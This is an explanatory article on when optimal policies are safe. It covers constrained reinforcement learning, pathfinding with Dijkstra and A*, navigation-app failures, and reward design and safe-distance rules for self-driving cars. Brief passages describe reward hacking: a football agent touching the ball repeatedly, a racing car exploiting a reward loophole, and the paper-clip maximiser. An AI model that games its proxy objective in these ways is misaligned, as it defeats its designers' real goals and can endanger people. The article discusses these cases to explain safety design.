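# When optimal policies are safe: large action spaces and optimisation with incomplete safety criteria

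## Policies, action spaces and safety limits

In artificial intelligence and operations research, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation a system may meet. An optimal policy scores at least as high on a stated objective as any other available policy. A program that finds the shortest route through a road network computes an optimal policy, and engineers who train a robot to walk try to get close to one.

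A policy is safe if it meets every safety criterion, meaning every condition that an acceptable policy has to meet, whether or not anyone has written it down. An optimiser is any procedure that looks for the best-scoring policy. A safety criterion affects which policy the optimiser selects only if it changes the score or rules out some policies, so a policy can score highly and still be unsafe.

For example, a delivery robot might have three plans for carrying parcels from a depot to a customer, where a plan is one complete sequence of actions.

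| Plan | Minutes saved per trip | Near misses with people per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 0 | 0 |
| Main road | 4 | 0 |
| Across a schoolyard | 10 | 0.5 |

The optimiser selects the schoolyard route if the operator scores only time, but the main road if the operator also requires zero near misses. It works without error in both cases, and the schoolyard is equally dangerous in both, so the choice changes only because the operator posed a different problem.

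### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in a state, which describes everything relevant to what can happen next, and it takes one action from its action space, the set of actions available to it. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the system receives a numerical reward. For the robot, the state might be the street corner where it stands, the actions might be the turnings it can take, and the reward might be −1 for each minute the chosen turning takes.

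Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write an MDP as a tuple (S, A, R, P, μ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of that move, and μ is the distribution of starting states. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s, so a policy may be random. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state. The score of a policy is its expected total reward:

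J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps but 0.84 after 17, so the quicker policy scores higher.

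The choice of state affects safety because rewards are functions of states and actions. If the robot's state records its street corner but not whether school is in session, no reward defined on that state can distinguish a crossing at noon from one at midnight. When sensors reveal only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and a good policy has to use the history of observations. Engineers approximate solutions to these problems because solving them exactly is, in Murphy's words, "wildly intractable".

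### Search and learning

There are two broad ways to find a high-scoring policy. Given a model of the transition probabilities and rewards, a program can compute the policy before the system acts, which is called planning or search. Without a model, the system has to learn from the results of its own actions, which is called reinforcement learning.

Value iteration is a simple planning method. It begins with a guess at the value of each state and then sweeps through the states repeatedly. In each sweep it replaces the value of a state by the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state:

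V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Murphy uses a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end, where only the bottom exit gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and every value starting at zero, the square beside the bottom exit is worth 1 after one sweep, the middle square is worth 0.9 after two, and the far square is worth 0.81 after three. The resulting policy is to move towards the bottom exit from every square. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A shortest-route problem has the same form, with a reward of −1 for each step until the goal.

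The method chooses a policy without listing all the possible ones. This is useful because there can be as many as A^S deterministic policies when each of S states has A actions. For example, four actions and twenty states allow more than a trillion policies.

A reinforcement learner learns by trying actions, without a table of their probable results. In Q-learning, one common method, it keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After each attempt, it shifts that estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It also has to try actions whose results it does not know, and a common rule is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time.

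*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) places dynamic programming, the family that includes value iteration, on one spectrum with methods that learn from experience. The two ends still differ sharply in practical safety, because a planning program tries out its bad policies inside a computer, while a learner outside a simulator tries them in the world. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial arm learning to assemble a new product, which may damage the plant or hurt people working nearby before it has learned.

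### Optimal for which objective, and among which policies

A policy is optimal only for a stated objective over a stated set of policies. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), efficient algorithms can solve for an optimal policy once someone has specified the policy space, the reward function and the detailed parameters of the environment. Changing any of these may change the optimal policy.

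In Murphy's corridor, changing the discount factor γ changes which actions are optimal, even though the corridor and its reward stay the same. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so both directions from the middle square score zero. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the score and the system can always turn round later, so both directions score one. Only a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes the shortest path to the exit the unique best choice from that square.

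The set of policies matters as well. Large problems have too many policies to search them all. Achiam and colleagues describe the usual compromise, which is to search a restricted class, such as neural networks of one fixed architecture, and improve the current policy in small steps. This produces a high-scoring policy with no proof that it is the best. Limiting the search this way is not a safety measure, because a weak search may miss the schoolyard only by chance, and a stronger search on the same score will find it.

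*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the designer's job as writing a reward that leads the system to accomplish the designer's goal when the system maximises it. In a maze, a reward of −1 per time step encourages the shortest path. The score that the optimiser maximises is called the proxy objective because it stands in for what the designers want. The two hardly differ in the maze, but they can in football. Murphy points out that a player rewarded for making contact with the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Reward hacking means scoring higher on the proxy objective while doing worse on the true one. The delivery robot's minutes saved are also a proxy objective, since the operator wants prompt delivery that endangers nobody.

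### Adding a limit

One remedy is to leave the reward alone and state the safety criterion separately. A constrained Markov decision process is an MDP with one or more cost functions, each with a limit. Achiam and colleagues define a cost C(s, a, s′) in the same way as a reward, and write J_C(π) for the expected discounted total cost of a policy. The problem is then:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

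where d is the limit. A policy that respects every limit is feasible, and the optimum is now the best of the feasible policies. For small problems with a known model, linear programming finds it.

The optimiser may trade a penalty against reward, which a constraint does not allow. Suppose the operator subtracts λ minutes from the robot's score for each near miss. The schoolyard then scores 10 − 0.5λ and the main road scores 4, so the schoolyard scores higher until λ reaches 12. If somebody opens a gate and the schoolyard route now saves 20 minutes, λ has to exceed 32 for the main road to score higher. A limit of zero near misses needs no such revision. Its effect on travel time is also easy to work out, since before the gate opens it adds six minutes to each trip, the difference between the two routes.

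The definition limits an expected value, and as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, a limit of this sort permits some trajectories to exceed it as long as others fall below. Suppose the limit is 0.1 near misses per trip instead of zero, and the robot can choose its route at random. The optimal policy then crosses the schoolyard on one trip in five and takes the main road otherwise, which saves more time on average (5.2 minutes) than always taking the main road. This policy satisfies the constraint because it averages exactly 0.1 near misses per trip, even though it still regularly sends the robot through the schoolyard.

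Averages also hide how the harm is distributed. A rate of 0.5 near misses per trip could mean one near miss on every second trip, or five on every tenth. The average is the same, but the chance that a given trip includes a near miss is 50 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Some bound an average, one bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the strictest must hold with probability one. The strict forms usually give more safety and less reward. The delivery robot's limit is zero because, at zero, a limit on the average is also a strict limit on each trip's total. The number of near misses on a trip cannot be negative, so it can average zero only if no trip has one.

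### Four kinds of ignorance

So far, we have assumed that the operator knows which safety criteria to specify. Operators often do not know this, and the remedy depends on what is missing. Near misses can serve as the example throughout, because they can be known, unmeasured, hard to define or overlooked.

In the easiest case, the operator knows both the limit and the costs. The operator has the table of three plans and has set the limit at zero, so only the computation remains.

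Now suppose that the robot has a sensor that registers near misses, but nobody has ever sent it across the schoolyard. The operator can measure the cost but does not know its values, and learning them means sending the robot across and risking near misses. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) addresses a problem of this kind, in which a cost function returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the system has to learn from data both that function and how the world responds to its actions.

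A related problem is much easier because the safety condition is known from the start. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) consider a robot that must cross a grid while avoiding a janitor who moves at random. Each movement has a cost that depends on the surface, and the robot learns that cost only by driving over it. But a model of how the janitor moves is given in advance, so Junges and colleagues can first compute a set of strategies that all keep the risk within a bound, and then let the robot explore within that set. If the safety cost were unknown, rather than the cost that measures performance, nobody could compute the whole set in advance.

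A better sensor does not help when nobody can specify what it should measure. A robot that passes a metre from a child may be acceptable at one speed and alarming at another, and people can recognise the alarming cases without being able to give a formula for them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) gives uncomfortable manoeuvres in driving and robot navigation as examples, and treats both the cost function and the threshold as unknown. People compare pairs of trajectories and label individual ones safe or unsafe, and the method fits a cost function scaled so that zero marks the limit. The constraint is therefore an estimate, and if it underestimates the cost, unsafe policies count as feasible.

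In the remaining case, which is the worst, nobody has thought about people in the schoolyard at all. This is a missing criterion, one that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints, so there is no cost function to measure and no question to put to anyone. The robot cuts through the schoolyard, delivers the parcels early, and satisfies every constraint on the operator's list. Murphy repeats an extreme version that he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a system rewarded for making paper clips converts the whole world into a paper clip factory because its user forgot to specify constraints such as not killing people.

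More computation does not help here, because the missing cost, C*, appears in neither the objective nor the limits in the formula for the constrained problem. The optimal policy therefore keeps C* low only by luck, or because some other feature of the problem happens to rule out the harmful plans. For example, a locked fence round the schoolyard would put the dangerous plan out of the optimiser's reach, even though the operator had still not thought of the children.

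A criterion can move from one of these conditions to another. After the first complaint from a parent, the operator can count the missing criterion, or at least ask about it. Most methods for handling incomplete criteria are meant to reveal what is missing with less harm than an incident would cause.

The person approving the robot sees a policy, its score and the constraints it satisfies. They must judge whether anything missing from the objective and constraints could make the policy unacceptable. That judgement starts with how many plans the optimiser can choose from, because a person can inspect three plans but not a trillion. The first practical step is to optimise under the known limits. The next is to find, by cautious trial, the limits that a sensor can register but nobody has measured, and then to learn from people the limits that nobody can write down. The remaining steps are to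 restrain the system where criteria may still be missing and to test the resulting policy before and during use.

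## Pathfinding: when the best route can be trusted

A person cannot inspect a trillion plans, but every plan in pathfinding consists of moves from a much shorter list, which a person can inspect instead.

Pathfinding means finding the route from one place to another with the lowest total cost. The map is a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), and each edge has a cost, such as a distance or a time. A route is a plan, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its edges.

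In a small example, the delivery robot's town has a depot S, a customer G and six junctions, A to F. The roads run both ways and take these times in minutes: S–A 3, S–B 6, S–E 4, A–B 2, A–C 8, B–D 5, C–G 7, D–G 4, E–F 4 and F–G 12. The main road, S–A–B–D–G, takes 14 minutes, and the long way round, S–A–C–G, takes 18. A path across the schoolyard from A to G takes 5 minutes and would cut the whole trip to 8, but the operator has left it off the map.

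### Dijkstra's algorithm

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised the standard method in 1956. Each node has a label, the shortest time from the depot found so far. The depot starts at zero and every other node at infinity. The algorithm repeatedly takes the unsettled node with the smallest label, settles it, and lowers the label of any neighbour that can be reached faster through it.

| Node settled | Minutes from S | Labels that change |
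|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | A becomes 3, E becomes 4, B becomes 6 |
| A | 3 | B falls to 5, C becomes 11 |
| E | 4 | F becomes 8 |
| B | 5 | D becomes 10 |
| F | 8 | G becomes 20 |
| D | 10 | G falls to 14 |
| C | 11 | None, since G by way of C would take 18 |
| G | 14 | The search stops |

G got its final label from D, D from B, B from A and A from S, so the route is S–A–B–D–G. The algorithm found a slower, 20-minute route to G when it settled F, but it doesn't stop until it settles G.

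Once the algorithm settles a node, that node's label is final. For example, the algorithm settles D at 10. Any other route to D must at some point reach an unsettled node, and the first one it reaches has a label of at least 10, because the algorithm always picks the smallest label. The rest of that route cannot take negative time, so it cannot reach D in less than 10 minutes. The same argument applies to every node, including G. The argument fails if an edge can have a negative weight.

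### A* and the lower bound

Dijkstra's algorithm settled all eight nodes, including E and F, which lie in the wrong direction. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, showed how to avoid some of this work without losing the guarantee. Their algorithm, A* (pronounced "A-star"), picks the node with the smallest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

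where g(n) is the shortest time found so far from the depot to node n, and h(n) is an estimate of the time from n to the goal. The estimate must never exceed the true remaining time, and an estimate with this property is called an admissible heuristic. Hart and colleagues give the example of the airline distance between two cities, since no road between them can be shorter. For the robot, the operator can divide the straight-line distance by the robot's top speed. Suppose this gives 7 minutes for S, 5 for A, 5 for B, 6 for C, 3 for D, and 11 for both E and F.

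| Node selected | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| A | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| G | 14 | 0 | 14 |

A* finds the same route after selecting five nodes instead of eight. It never selects E, whose f is 15, or C, whose f is 17, because no route through either can total less than 14.

The proof that the route is shortest works by contradiction. Suppose A* were about to stop with a route of 15 minutes when one of 14 existed. Some node on the 14-minute route must have been reached by the shortest route to it but not yet explored further. Its g is exact and its h is no higher than the true remaining time, so its f is at most 14. A* always picks the node with the smallest f, so it would have picked this one before stopping at 15. Hart and colleagues also require every edge to have at least some fixed positive length, which ensures that the search ends.

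The guarantee no longer holds if the estimate can be too high. If the estimate for B rises to 15 minutes when the true remaining time is 9, B's f becomes 20. A* then explores E and C first, reaches G through C with an f of 18, and stops, so the robot takes the longer route. An estimate of zero everywhere is always admissible and makes A* equivalent to Dijkstra's algorithm.

### Why the shortest route is usually safe

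These proofs show only that a route is the shortest, not that it is safe. If the operator puts the schoolyard path back on the map, both algorithms return the 8-minute route, which is provably the shortest. The answer is usually safe because of how people set up the problem.

The moves are known in advance. The robot's map has ten roads, and the search can only combine them. In larger problems, the written list is often replaced by a rule that generates the moves available at each node, as in Hart and colleagues' work, but no route can include a move that the rule doesn't generate.

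The effects of the moves are known too. Taking the road from B to D puts the robot at D five minutes later.

It is also easy to forbid a move, because deleting one edge removes every route that uses it, however much time those routes would save. Lorente Martínez points out in *When Accidents Become Design Choices* that a navigation system's search doesn't consider driving the wrong way down a road. A* still finds the best remaining route after a deletion. Removing a road can't shorten the remaining journey, so an estimate that was never too high stays that way, though adding a road could make it too high.

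Finally, the output is only a route. A driver, or a controller with its own sensors, follows it and can stop if something is wrong.

Anyone who has to decide whether to trust a search result can turn these conditions into four questions:

1. Does the search have the complete list of moves, or the rule that generates them, before anything starts to move?
2. Does each move really have the effect and the cost that the map gives it?
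3. Can someone recognise every unacceptable move by looking at that move alone, and delete it?
4. Does a person or a separate system check the route while carrying it out, with time to stop?

The third question needs care because a route can be unacceptable even when every road on it is acceptable. This is true of the 14-minute route if the robot's battery lasts only 12 minutes. The usual fix is to make the remaining charge part of the node, so that "at D with two minutes left" and "at D with six minutes left" become different nodes. The move from the first of these to G can then be removed.

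### When the map is wrong

Suppose the bridge on the road from B to D has collapsed, but the map still shows a five-minute crossing. A* returns the main road as before. The proof is still correct for the graph, but the best route in the town is now the long way round.

A fatal accident in North Carolina followed this pattern, according to a lawsuit by the victim's family. Schoenbaum (2023), in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*, reports that Philip Paxson was driving home through an unfamiliar neighbourhood in September 2022 when Google Maps allegedly directed him over a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His car fell about 20 feet and he drowned. The court filing includes emails from a resident who had reported the error through the app in September 2020, and a reply from Google two months later confirming that it was reviewing her correction. The family alleges that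 Google took no further action. These allegations come from one side of a legal dispute, but if the emails are genuine, the resident warned Google two years before Paxson died.

A map can also leave out a road that exists. In September 2026 Google Maps showed part of the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. According to Kurir's *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u*, the app sent cars, camper vans and a large bus down a single-lane country road, where a journey of about ten minutes took up to 45. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents of three villages could not get out. Leaving out a road is therefore not always the cautious mistake, because it diverts traffic onto other roads.

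In other cases the road exists but is much worse than its weight in the route search suggests. *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) describes a shortcut that the app offered to drivers returning from Las Vegas in November 2023. The shortcut turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert, and Google apologised. Lorente Martínez lists unpaved ground among the options that a route search never considers, but the search can exclude a track only if the map marks it as unpaved.

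Map errors become apparent when predictions fail, such as when a ten-minute road takes 45 minutes or drivers turn back where the map shows a through road. Fixing the error requires correcting the edge and searching again, without changing the algorithm. Travellers' safety depends on how quickly the correction reaches the map and whether anything protects them until then.

### When nobody checks the route

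Drivers are the obvious safeguard against a bad route, but they are unreliable. In Pittsburgh, Apple Maps and 511PA, a state transport department website, sent drivers down a street closed for bridge works. In WPXI's *Some GPS programs guiding drivers to closed Commercial Street* (2026), a resident said that about 40 cars were passing between the road-closed signs every 15 minutes. The department had reported the error, but the directions were still wrong days later.

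Unlike those drivers, Paxson probably could not see that the route was wrong. He was driving late at night, and state troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the bridge, according to WWAY's *Family sues Google alleging its Maps app led NC father to drive* (2023). A driver can serve as a check on the app only if the danger is visible in time and the driver trusts what they see over the app. Vehicles turning round beyond a barrier are a sign that this check has failed. A barrier that cars cannot get past fixes the problem at one site. A robot needs a separate controller that stops it when its sensors find no road ahead, regardless of the planned route.

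### When other people bear the cost

The next kind of failure can happen even when the map is accurate and the driver is attentive. Lorente Martínez argues that route planners treat traffic as a fixed part of the environment, although the routes they recommend help to create it. This does little harm while roads are quiet. But when a main road jams, each driver's best option may be to cut through narrow residential streets, a practice known as rat-running. He cites an experiment by Aya Kojima and colleagues, who found that some navigation systems encourage rat-running and argued that it puts pedestrians at greater risk.

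Suppose 1,000 cars set out at once. The main road always takes 20 minutes. A residential street takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars that use it. If a planner finds the best route for each car separately, it keeps sending cars down the street until the street is no faster than the main road, which happens when all 1,000 are on it. Every driver then takes 20 minutes, the same as on the main road, and 1,000 cars drive past the residents' homes. If half the cars kept to the main road, the others would take 15 minutes and the average would fall to 17.5 minutes.

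One car on the street is harmless, and the people who live there need to use it, so no single move is clearly unacceptable. Lorente Martínez therefore proposes what he calls a hybrid strategy, which still looks for a good route for each user but counts a route's burden on everyone else against it. One version uses an artificial currency that drivers cannot buy. They spend it on routes that burden others and earn it on routes that help. He acknowledges that companies have little reason to offer their users slower routes, and that the scheme would work properly only if all navigation services joined. He also concedes that it is hard to tell how much of the damage these services cause, but argues that a harmful side effect becomes a design choice once designers know about it and leave it in place.

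Google has since tried a modest version of the idea. unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten American cities by researchers from Google, Berkeley and Stanford. They rerouted fewer than 2 per cent of trips away from about 100 congested road segments in each city, which added an average of about 30 seconds to each diverted trip. iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* explains that they alternated days of rerouting with days of normal routing to measure the difference. Average speed on the targeted segments rose by about 2 per cent. The gain across all the affected roads was only 0.35 per cent, according to Vezess' *Beismerte a Google* (2026).

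The experiment shows that a planner can take some account of other drivers with little disadvantage to each user. It provides much less evidence about the effects on residents, because its main results concern speed, travel time and emissions. In the calculation above, the plan with the best average still sends 500 cars down the residential street. The researchers also restricted diversions to similar kinds of road, and this separate safeguard is probably more important for people living on side streets.

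This failure is hard to see in a navigation company's own data, since every user gets a fast route. The evidence comes from traffic counts on the affected streets and complaints from residents who hadn't asked for a route. The company can mark those streets on its map as closed to through traffic but open for journeys that start or end there.

### When the map appears only on the way

All these repairs correct an existing map. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no map and must discover the walls as it goes, and deleting every move that would hit a visible wall is not enough to keep it safe.

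*Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (Janson, Hu and Pavone, 2018) studies this problem. In one of its simulations, a robot has a top speed of 6 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 18 metres to stop from top speed. If such a robot were travelling at top speed and could see only 10 metres ahead when a wall came into view across a narrow corridor, it would hit the wall at 4 metres per second even with full braking from that moment. The robot made the collision unavoidable earlier, when it sped up with no obstacle in sight.

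An inevitable collision state is one from which every possible sequence of actions ends in a collision. The state includes speed as well as position, so a collision can be inevitable at full speed from a spot in the corridor that is safe at walking pace.

Janson and colleagues call a policy safe only if its actions avoid collision in every environment that matches what the robot has seen so far. A safe policy therefore never takes an action that leads into an inevitable collision state when all unseen space is treated as a possible obstacle. Otherwise, the robot would be certain to crash in at least one possible environment, the one where everything unseen is solid. A policy that allows such actions might never crash in practice, but nobody can guarantee that it won't.

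Under this rule, a robot without a complete map has to drive slowly enough to stop within the space it can see. In the example, this limits it to just under 4.5 metres per second in an empty corridor, where it could drive at top speed if it had a complete map. Janson and colleagues prove that no safe policy can be faster than the best route under this rule, and that a policy matches that time if it starts with a correct guess about the unseen part of the map. A wrong guess makes the trip longer but cannot cause a collision.

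An engineer can find this failure before any accident by comparing stopping distance with sensor range. Janson and colleagues prevent it by allowing an action only if the robot could then brake to a stop, straight ahead or to the left or right, within space it has already seen to be clear. The robot replans after each action. In simulations on 500 random hallway maps, the method had no collisions, by design. An earlier method that weighed the probability of collision against speed would have needed to accept a collision risk of roughly 5 per cent to be as fast. The robot also took corners wide without being programmed to, because seeing round them sooner let it go faster.

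The guarantee holds only if obstacles stay still, sensors make no errors and the robot always knows its own position. It covers collisions with walls and furniture, but not with a child who runs into the corridor.

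## Driving: why the best-scoring behaviour needs more than a good score

Unlike a robot in an empty hallway, a car in a city shares its space with people who move and react to it. A navigation app leaves the driver to deal with those people. A self-driving car has to choose its own steering and speed around them, and most of the conditions that make a shortest route trustworthy no longer hold.

| | Finding a route | Driving the car |
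|---|---|---|
| Actions | A written list of roads | Any steering angle and any braking or acceleration the car can produce, many times a second |
| Knowledge of effects | The map gives each road's end point and travel time | Effects depend on speed, grip, visibility and what others do next |
| Other people's reactions | The planner ignores them, which does little harm on quiet roads | They are part of the effect of almost every action |
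| Completeness of the safety criteria | Nearly complete, because most bad moves are visible on the map | Never known to be complete, because most criteria depend on circumstances |
| Reversibility | The driver can turn round | A collision is permanent, and may be unavoidable well before impact |
| Who carries out the plan | A driver or a separate controller | The system that chose it |

Engineers can list every action the car can take, because they know the range of its steering and brakes, but the list doesn't help them find the bad plans. Suppose the car picks one of ten steering angles and one of ten levels of braking or acceleration, ten times a second. That makes 100 actions at each step and 100¹⁰ plans, or a hundred billion billion, for one second of driving. There are also no actions to delete from the list, because none is bad in itself. Full braking, for example, is right when a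 bus stops ahead but dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

In pathfinding, the operator could deal with a weak battery by adding the remaining charge to each node. A car's state can also include speeds and distances, and the best driving rules rely on them. But the safety of a plan also depends on what other people are about to do, which no sensor measures.

Simulators only partly fill this gap. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a simulator that predicts the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. Engineers then adopt a new policy that very occasionally does something odd, which confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not model that confusion, because the old policy never caused it. Its accuracy for the old policy therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy for the new one.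 This is a problem for optimising in a simulator, because optimisation is meant to produce a new policy.

The remaining safeguard for a route is a driver who can stop the car. A driverless car may have only a remote operator, who needs time to connect and understand the scene. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres every second while the operator does this.

### Putting everything into the score

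If nobody can rule out the bad plans, the designer can try to make them score badly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what such a score might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to measure each of these and convert them all into one unit.

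Even progress is difficult to measure. One obvious measure, the proportion of the route completed, gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels, because it never strands its passengers.

They collected 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving, to see how researchers handle these difficulties. These included every such paper they found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue when the survey began, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They picked ten arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to those papers' authors for missing details. Then they applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four in the table below means the reward function has a flaw, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

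| Check | Problem to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Extra reward for a style of driving, with no guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers clearly shaped the reward; none of the 8 of these studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| Wrong preferences | A higher score for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of the 9 reward functions that allowed the comparison |
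| Wrong tolerance of risk | Driving outscores parking at a crash rate people would reject | All 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the score | No blatant cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but does not affect the score | No count |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome that affects the score twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Repeated changes to the reward until the trained car behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
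| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions | 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping means rewarding the learner for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. It speeds up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Similarly, in the mild loophole in the table, a car in a racing game missed the fastest line because its reward favoured keeping to the middle of the track.

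To test for wrong preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. One reward function, written for a roundabout, gives about 5 points for each tenth of a second at the ideal speed and deducts 10 for a collision. By their estimate, the crashed car scores 601.5 and the parked car scores −50. A designer who checked only that the function rewards moving and penalises crashing might well think it was sensible.

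Such flaws probably survive because designers work by trial and error. A designer who sees the car misbehave changes the weights and trains it again, which removes the faults that show up in that test. The designer then uses the same weights in longer training runs and new situations, where nobody has checked their effects.

### Turning a reward function into a crash rate

Checking for risk tolerance requires only arithmetic, not a training run. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per crash, while a parked car scores zero. A car that crashes once every D kilometres scores D − 100 points over that distance. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked whenever crashes are rarer than one per 100 km.

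For more complicated rewards, Knox and colleagues look for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and parking score the same:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total score of a trip. At this point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. A crashed trip covers half a trip length, so the distance per crash is p/(1 − p) + 0.5 trip lengths.

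They applied this to a reward function for crossing a junction. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. A four-second crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1. Driving and waiting therefore score the same when the probability of a successful crossing is p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83, which is about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one crash every 110 metres. The crash penalty is far too small, even though it is ten times the reward for success.

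The strictest of the nine reward functions breaks even at one crash per 1.02 km. That is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, according to Knox and colleagues, so those drivers would cover roughly 2,000 km per crash. Knox and colleagues had to assume some of the speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine reward functions was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But no reasonable change to the assumptions would close a gap that large.

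These figures show how much danger the optimiser may introduce to get a higher score. They don't predict how often a trained car will crash. With a reward of 1 point per kilometre, a car that speeds up from 40 to 50 km/h earns 10 more points per hour. The faster policy therefore scores higher as long as it causes less than one extra crash every ten hours.

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. A policy that is just starting to learn crashes often, so a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value. Either way, whoever approves the car should repeat the calculation on the final reward.

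A large enough penalty prevents crashes that the optimiser can predict, but it doesn't determine how far the car should stay from other road users when the optimiser can't predict what they will do.

### A rule for keeping a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, wrote explicit rules for this. They start from the fact that nothing can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if the drivers around it decide to hit it, and it can avoid that risk only by staying parked. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, therefore aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

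The model expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A car should not hit the one in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It should take care where it can't see far, and it should avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

For the rule about the car in front, they work out the smallest safe gap by assuming the worst. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only gently. The gap has to be at least

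d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the most the front car can brake. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres before it responds, reaching 21 metres per second, and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

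The proof that this rule prevents rear-end collisions uses induction. A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. Two cars can't collide without first being in a dangerous situation, and at the moment it becomes dangerous, the gap is still just large enough for the rear car to stop. The rule requires the rear car to respond within ρ seconds, keep braking until the danger is over or it has stopped, and not set off again while the situation is dangerous. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of the result for motion along the lane, and uses checks derived from the same model to compare the model with simulated cars.

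The rule works with any planner. Each nearby car puts an upper limit on acceleration, and the planner may choose any action within the lowest of these limits. The rule rules out moves much as a route planner excludes roads, but which moves are excluded depends on speed and distance.

The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the formula can no longer subtract its 25-metre braking distance, and the safe gap grows to about 65 metres. A car that kept the 40-metre gap and responded as slowly as the formula allows would hit the wreck at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h. If rain reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8, the safe gap grows to about 59 metres.

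A more cautious designer could assume that the car in front can brake infinitely hard, which means treating it as if it were already standing still. The robot in the unfamiliar building was similarly cautious when it treated unseen space as solid. On a busy road, though, this assumption would prevent a normal flow of traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. A company can at least check its own recordings for vehicles ahead that braked harder than the assumed maximum, and treat each one as a warning even if no crash followed.

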